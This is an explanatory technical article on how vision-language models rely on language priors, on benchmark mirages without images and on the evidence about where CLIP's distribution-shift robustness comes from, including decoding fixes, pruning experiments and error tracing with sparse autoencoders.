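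Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six established benchmarks without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Each model's average score was between 70 and 80%. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99% and were highest on medical benchmarks.

The mirage score is inflated because it doesn't correct for guessing. On a test with four options, a model that gets 60% with images and 45% without has a mirage score of 45/60, or 75%. Subtracting 25 points for guessing from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 20/35, or 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

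*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a plausible reason for mirages. Ordinary training pairs every question with its proper image, so the loss never covers cases where the image is missing or wrong, and the model answers as if it had filled in the picture from the question. In the banana example's terms, the visual factor is 1, and the model reports the prior as if it had seen the answer.

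The remedy is to train on such cases. A first stage uses a contrastive loss to teach the model to tell a question's correct image from incorrect ones, and the training changes only small parts added to the language model. This eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining errors were on real images of the right kind but from the wrong case, such as another patient's scan. To catch these, the model has to understand what the image shows, which it hardly needs to do to notice a blank one. The trained model also sometimes declined to answer when given the correct image.

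### Extra legs and misleading text

Removing the image doesn't show what a model does when it has one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked chat models to count the legs in generated pictures of 91 well-known animals, 23 of them birds with three legs and 68 of them mammals with five. Each picture came in three sizes, so the 273 images show only 91 different animals. A model that has often read that dogs have four legs has a strong prior for "four".

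*Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) reports that even OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lean towards the familiar answer when an image shows an extra leg or a subtly altered brand logo. It also reports that prompts directing two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, to particular parts of the image can remove this bias. If so, at least in those cases, the image features already contain information about the extra leg, but the model isn't using it.

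A wrong count doesn't always come from a language prior, since chat models also miscount ordinary objects, as tests by Kamath and colleagues showed. When a model is shown a five-legged dog, the wrong answer "four" suggests a prior, but "six" does not. Correct answers about normal dogs can't show whether the model relied on the prior or the picture, because both lead to "four".

The user's own text can create a prior within a single prompt. *Words or Vision* (2025) added correct, wrong or irrelevant text to visual questions. When the text and the image led to different answers, most models gave the text's answer more than half the time. Open models did so more often than proprietary ones, and Claude Sonnet was the most robust.

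Trusting the text is sensible if users usually tell the truth, so a high ratio of answers that follow the text isn't a fault in itself. Following wrong text as readily as correct text is a better sign of trouble. Qwen2-VL-7B mostly kept to the image, but it sided with the text in 29% of conflicts when the text was wrong and in 13% when the text was correct. Chen and Ghadiyaram found that misleading text supplied alongside an image was about as effective at misleading models as misleading words written inside it.

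### Visual contrastive decoding

Retraining is expensive, so several methods try to weaken the prior while the model is answering. The best known is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), from *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). The model runs twice, once on the image $v$ and once on a copy $v'$ covered in noise. What it still answers from the noisy copy should mostly be prior, so the method subtracts it:

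$$p_{\text{VCD}}(y)=\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,q)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid v',q)\big],$$

where $y$ is a possible next word, the logit is the model's raw score for it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. A second rule, the plausibility constraint, discards any word whose original probability is below some fraction of the top word's.

For the banana, suppose the noise destroys all visual evidence. The model then gives yellow 3 to 1 on the real image and 9 to 1 on the noisy one. Working through the formula, the new odds for yellow are

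$$\frac{3^{\,1+\alpha}}{9^{\,\alpha}}=9\times\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ the odds are even, and with $\alpha=2$ they are 3 to 1 for green. The method keeps the prior but counts the visual evidence $1+\alpha$ times, which helps when that evidence is right and hurts when it is a misreading.

The usual test is POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a photograph. The correct answer is "yes" half the time. The absent objects are random ones, popular ones or, in the adversarial version, ones that usually appear alongside what is in the picture. In the original VCD paper, the method raised accuracy by up to 5.8 points. All models did worst on the adversarial questions, which fits the idea that they rely on which objects usually occur together.

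*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) disputes that these gains come from better use of the image. One objection is that the fair baseline is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. A model that samples its answers and gives the right one a probability of 95% will be wrong one time in twenty. The plausibility constraint can discard the 5% option, so the model always chooses the top answer, but greedy decoding does the same without a noisy image.

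The other objection is that VCD pushes models towards "yes". The table shows accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, in percent, on two parts of POPE.

| Part of POPE and measure | Greedy decoding | VCD | Noisy image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects: accuracy | 87.1 | 88.6 | 76.7 |
| COCO, random objects: "yes" answers | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.2 |
| GQA, adversarial objects: accuracy | 80.9 | 78.0 | 71.5 |
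| GQA, adversarial objects: "yes" answers | 54.0 | 63.3 | 41.3 |

The model says "yes" less often when given only the noisy image, so subtracting the scores from that image makes "yes" more likely. This helped on the first set, where the model had said "yes" too rarely, and hurt on the second, where it already said "yes" too often. With the noisy image, the model still answered 71.5 to 76.7% of yes/no questions correctly (last column), which casts doubt on the premise that those scores reflect only the language prior. Either the noise left much of the picture recognisable or many questions were guessable. If the picture was still recognisable, VCD subtracts real evidence along with the prior.

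VCD doesn't always push models towards "yes". In tests of MiniGPT-4 for *HALC* (2024), which proposes a rival method, the model with greedy decoding answered "yes" to 98% of the questions about objects that were present, and with VCD to 76%. Overall accuracy hardly changed on random questions (61.0% against 60.3%) and rose by two points on popular ones. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024), which proposes another rival method, adds that VCD is sensitive to its settings. Rivals have a reason to find fault, but their figures support the sceptics' view that the gain over greedy decoding is small and depends on the model and the questions.

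### What a high blind score proves

A high score without images can have several causes besides the model ignoring pictures. A model can answer some questions from knowledge alone, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which appears beside a map in one benchmark. Other questions contain their own answer, such as one that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle".

Cues can also be too subtle for a person to spot. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only language model, with three billion parameters, on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark on chest X-rays. Without the X-rays, it beat every frontier model they compared it with on the held-out test questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base model came out a year before the benchmark, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation. The benchmark's wording therefore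 predicts its answers, but the result doesn't show that the larger models use the same patterns.

A chat model that does much better without images than the language model it is built on may have been trained on the questions, although the gap can also appear when the language model refuses to answer. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which they attribute to knowledge of the datasets.

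Asking a model to guess is a common way to find questions it can answer without the image, but a benchmark filtered this way will still contain some. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told there was no image and asked to guess than when the prompt implied there was one. Asadi and colleagues suspect that being asked to guess makes models more cautious.

A model's accuracy without images doesn't show whether it uses an image when it has one. Suppose it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without images and 75 with them. It may be answering 70 from habit and using the image for only five, or it may be using the image for all 75, including 70 it could have guessed. *Mirage Probes* (2026) faces the same problem. It labels an answer as mirage-like by comparing the model's responses with and without the image, then tests whether the label can be recovered from the model's internal representations.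 It calls the label a proxy because nobody can observe a mirage directly when an image is present. For example, a model may answer "yellow" for a photo of a yellow banana whether or not it used the photo.

A test that distinguishes answers based on the image from answers based on language priors must change the correct answer while keeping the question the same. VQA v2 does this with pairs of similar images. Another example is asking how many legs a dog has when the image shows a dog with five. A model that relies on language priors will give the same answer to both images in a pair and get at least one wrong, however high its score on the original questions.

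## Language, data or objective as the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP shares many weaknesses with earlier classifiers and has some new ones, but it loses far less accuracy than most ImageNet classifiers when the test images change, for example to sketches, cartoons or objects photographed from odd angles. Its developers changed the training images, the text and the loss all at once, so any of these could explain the gain in robustness.

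### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other test sets, so raw accuracy on shifted images mixes robustness with general skill. Taori and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020. They plotted many ImageNet-trained classifiers, with accuracy on ImageNet on one axis and accuracy on the shifted images on the other, and fitted a trend line $\beta$. The effective robustness of a new model $f$ is its height above that line:

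$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

Common test sets for distribution shift are ImageNetV2 (collected by repeating ImageNet's original process), ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ObjectNet (objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified).

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem From High Train-Test Similarity?*, for example, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on about 200 million LAION pairs plus ImageNet. It scored 68.7% on ImageNet and 50.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. The trend line predicts only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch at that ImageNet accuracy, so the model's effective robustness is about 36 points.

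In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted images by up to 75%. When they trained a linear classifier on the same CLIP features using ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The losses ranged from 1.9 points on ImageNet-A to 4.7 on ImageNet-R, and accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Nearly all of the effective robustness disappeared. The team asked whether the classifier had gained accuracy by exploiting spurious correlations but had no confident answer.

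A model with high effective robustness can still rely on shortcuts. Radford and colleagues warned that a zero-shot model can exploit spurious correlations that hold in both its training and test data. CLIP also did badly on images unlike those in its training data. It classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels, and the team found almost no similar images in the training data.

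CLIP's measured advantage also depends on the choice of trend line. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports that Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement with the web photographs of YFCC-15M as a second reference alongside ImageNet, and found no model, including CLIP, significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's advantage therefore comes from comparing it with models trained on ImageNet alone. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's gains are largely limited to natural shifts such as the five above, and that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

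### Testing the possible causes one at a time

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of the gain.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | None, although accuracy changed |
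| Choice of training images | Training on YFCC instead of ImageNet | Large gain |
| Captions during training | Training with captions and with labels on the same images | None |
| Wording of the class descriptions | Over a hundred prompt variations | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive models trained on ImageNet | Little or none |

Some prompt wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy. Replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set.

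To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained one ResNet-50 on this text with CLIP's loss and another on the class labels. The two models fell on roughly the same robustness trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The model trained on captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for the model trained on labels. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

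This comparison's strength is that it holds the images fixed, but people had already selected those images for ImageNet. Language might help more with varied images. The models were also weak, with the captioned one scoring 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so a difference between them would be hard to detect.

In a second experiment with more varied images, Fang and colleagues first trained a vision transformer on the 14.8 million YFCC-15M images without their captions, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered versions of the same image. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose text matched exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on them with the matched class as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted sets, nearly matching a CLIP model trained on all the captions, which scored 37.9% and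 19.9%.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images determine CLIP's robustness almost entirely. Language helps indirectly, because developers can use a far wider range of images when nobody has to label them consistently. The YFCC experiment still relies on captions to find the labels, so it shows that the model needs very little language, but not that it needs none.

Crabbé and colleagues looked inside the networks for signs of these differences. CLIP models trained on varied web data encoded many distinct concepts, but so did the less robust ones trained on ImageNet's recovered captions. Language supervision therefore seems to enrich the features without making the classifier robust. Only robust models had outlier features, which are single activations far larger than the rest. These features are an imperfect sign of robustness, because CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lost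 them but kept some of their robustness.

### Removing images that resemble the tests

If CLIP's advantage comes mainly from the choice of training images, it could be trivial. LAION contains many sketches, and a model trained on sketches should do well on ImageNet-Sketch. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained model correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no similar training image and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

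They removed this advantage as follows:

1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, measured by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings.
2. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining LAION images plus ImageNet.

After this pruning, each test image is as far from its nearest training image as it is for an ImageNet classifier. The table shows accuracy in percent.

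| Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 59.7 | 44.0 |
| 8.3 million similar to Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 59.5 | 44.1 |
| 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| 12.4 million similar to any of the six sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 58.6 | 44.4 |

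Pruning lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points, but the model was still about 31 points above the trend line. Close matches to the test images thus account for roughly 5 of the original 36 points above the line.

The pruned data still contained many sketches. For a test image of a sketched dog, the method deletes very similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and houses. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that a model might combine sketched cats with photographed dogs to recognise a sketched dog. Their experiment rules out copying from close matches as the main explanation, but it doesn't test how CLIP would handle a style absent from its training data.

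### How captions could help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, disagree that the images alone explain CLIP's robustness. They analyse a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and prove that the loss and the captions can both make a classifier more robust.

Take cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. Let $z_{\text{animal}}$ average +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with variance $\sigma^2$ because individual animals look different. Let $z_{\text{ground}}$ be close to +1 on grass and −1 on sand, and let $p$ be the share of training images in which the ground suits the animal. In the simplified model, the score for "cow" is approximately

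$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{animal}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{ground}},$$

and a positive score means "cow". Each weight measures how strongly a feature in the images varies together with the animal feature in the captions. If $\sigma=1$ and $p$ is close to 1, the weights are 2 and 1. An average cow on sand then scores $2-1=1$, which is right.

The contrastive loss is lower when the model can tell one cow's caption from another's, so the model has to learn how cows vary. Learning that variation doesn't help a classifier trained on labels, which relies instead on the grass because it looks much the same in every picture. Xue and colleagues prove that when the ground doesn't match the animal, the label-trained classifier is right at most a third of the time, while the contrastive model is right about 69% of the time with $\sigma=1$.

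The advantage depends on captions that describe the particular animal. If the captions identify it only as a "cow", the first weight drops from 2 to 1. The cow on sand then scores 0, and accuracy on such images falls to about 50%. Describing the grass in more detail doesn't help.

The second mechanism works across classes. Most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, but a photograph of a wolf may have a bare tree in the background. If its caption mentions the tree, a contrastive model can learn that trees need not be green, whereas a label such as "wolf" omits this information. In the paper's example, where the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the true one, a classifier trained on labels reaches at most 60% accuracy. The proof that the contrastive model reaches 100% requires enough classes to share features, about 3,600 with the example's numbers, which is more than three times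 as many as ImageNet has.

These conditions may explain the conflict with Fang and colleagues' findings. ImageNet has few classes by this standard, and Flickr titles such as "Reflected Duck" rarely describe what distinguishes one duck from another. Web captions also leave out much of what a picture shows, so they may achieve less than good captions could under the theory.

Xue and colleagues also trained models on COCO and Conceptual Captions. Contrastive training gave higher effective robustness than training on labels, and replacing the captions with bare class names reduced that robustness. But they trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders, and the contrastive models were less accurate than the label-trained models on ImageNet and about equally accurate on the shifted sets.

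*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) compares CLIP with matched SimCLR models and also finds that the effect of language supervision depends on the training data, specifically the amount of data and how descriptive and variable the captions are. In some settings, SimCLR couldn't match CLIP's performance with any number of images, while in others language supervision made performance worse. The study measured how well the features transfer to new recognition tasks, not robustness.

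### Encoders trained without captions at larger scale

Fan and colleagues showed that image-only encoders can learn to read. In the same experiments, they compared such encoders with CLIP models trained on the same web images, at sizes from one to seven billion parameters, and averaged the scores over 16 sets of questions about images.

At two billion parameters, CLIP was slightly ahead, with 53.0% against 50.8%. CLIP largely stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, while the image-only models kept improving and were ahead from five billion. Image-only models trained on ImageNet instead did worse and did not improve with size, so the choice of images mattered a great deal here too.

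With more training data, the features of the image-only encoders also became more similar in structure to a language model's representations of the matching captions. Some of what people credit to language supervision may therefore be learnable from varied images. Fan and colleagues measured what the encoders can do but did not test whether they rely on backgrounds or other spurious cues. Zero-shot effective robustness doesn't apply to image-only encoders, because they have no text encoder.

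### Tracing errors to parts of the embedding

None of these comparisons shows which cue caused a particular mistake. *From What to How*, by Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), traces mistakes to components of CLIP's image embedding, using four sizes of encoder from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. For each one they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the final class token $\mathbf{x}$ as a combination of a few learned directions:

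$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i a_i\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The autoencoder has 30,000 directions $\mathbf{v}_i$, and at most 64 of them have a non-zero activation $a_i$ for any image. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but many of these directions respond to one, such as a car logo, a watermark or clip art.

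The team then estimated how much each component contributes to the similarity $y$ between the image and a class description, by multiplying the component's activation by the rate at which $y$ changes with it:

$$R_j=a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\;\propto\;a_j\big[\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{t})-y\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{x})\big],$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is the embedding of the description and the cosines are taken in the shared image-text space. A simpler method, called Logit Lens, uses only the first cosine. It ignores how active the component is in this image and what else the image contains. The second term is a correction for length. A component that points the same way as the whole embedding mostly makes it longer, which doesn't change a cosine similarity.

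To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues switched off components in order of estimated importance and measured how much the similarity fell, then started with all components off and switched them back on. Gradient-based scores, including this one, did best overall. Multiplying the activation by the Logit Lens score did about as well when removing components but often worse when restoring them.

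They used the scores to search ViT-B/16 for mistakes:

1. For each ImageNet class, compute every component's contribution on about 200 images of that class, and record the mean and standard deviation.
2. Collect images of other classes that nevertheless match the class description closely.
3. Flag any component whose contribution to such a match is more than three standard deviations above its usual mean.
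4. Inspect the flagged components by hand.

The table gives the number of cases and how much two wording changes shift AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a true image of the class scores higher than a misleading one.

| Cause of the mistake | Cases | Longer class description | Sentence templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word ("crane") | 76 | +0.135 | +0.020 |
| Compound noun ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | +0.060 | −0.001 |
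| Text in the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.063 |
| Visual correlation | 57 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

Two thirds of the cases come from the class name rather than the picture. The visual correlations appear to include artifacts the team took from earlier ImageNet work, so the search itself may have found far fewer than 57.

The choice of test cases probably exaggerates both CLIP's advantage over linear classifiers on visual correlations and its disadvantage on ambiguous names and text in images. The artifacts from earlier work favour CLIP's text-based classifier. The other cases came from a search that collected only that classifier's mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage. A linear classifier also can't confuse the two meanings of "crane", because it learns each class from images and doesn't use the class name.

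### Features, classifier or wording

Both kinds of classifier compare an image embedding with one vector per class, $\mathbf{w}_a$ for class $a$ and $\mathbf{w}_b$ for class $b$. If a cue shifts the image embedding by $\mathbf{d}$, the lead of $a$ over $b$ changes by

$$\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_a-\mathbf{w}_b),$$

ignoring small changes in the embedding's length. The cue does no harm if the encoder doesn't register it ($\mathbf{d}=0$) or if the class vectors treat it alike. The encoder determines $\mathbf{d}$. The class vectors come from labels in a linear classifier and from the wording of the descriptions in zero-shot classification. Changing one of these while holding the others fixed shows where a shortcut can be removed.

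Dreyer and colleagues did this for a skin lesion classifier. They took image embeddings from WhyLesionCLIP, the model that Hufe and colleagues had attacked with printed diagnoses, and trained a linear classifier to separate melanomas from other lesions. Two of its most influential components responded to red or pink tones in the background, which the classifier treated as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the test images raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8% but lowered it on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%, which in a clinic would mean more missed cancers.

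They repaired the classifier without changing the encoder. First they estimated the red direction $\mathbf{u}$ by subtracting the average embedding of images with little red from that of images with a lot. Then they retrained the classifier on embeddings altered by a random amount of red:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,(r-0.5)\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\alpha=0.5$. Because the added red has nothing to do with the diagnosis, a classifier that relies on it makes more training errors. Adding red to the images now lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The main red component had begun to count towards melanoma, which is reasonable if the lesion itself is red. The encoder's sensitivity to red was therefore not a fault in itself. The original classifier had learned to use it wrongly from its training labels.

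The ImageNet classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's features fits the same pattern, since training on the labels changed only the class vectors. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on labels can also change the features, as the loss of shape bias shows.

Ambiguous class names are the clearest wording problem. A longer description changes $\mathbf{w}$ but not the image embedding, and it produced the largest gain in the table. Even unambiguous names can fit a test set badly. One of Radford and colleagues' video datasets has a "person" class, which an ImageNet classifier can only approximate by combining its classes for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. Writing class names for each dataset raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly on the few datasets whose classes didn't match ImageNet's. Fang and colleagues' prompt variations did not have this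 advantage, because they all described the same ImageNet classes.

Changing the prompt wording doesn't help with the visual correlations in the table and only partly helps with text in images. Templates and longer descriptions together raised the AUROC for text by 0.117, perhaps because a single printed word matches a long sentence less closely than a bare class name. But the image embedding still contains the written word. In the 2021 typographic attacks, the word also misled a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so replacing the text-based classifier doesn't remove the problem. Switching off the encoder's text-reading heads works better because it reduces $\mathbf{d}$ itself.
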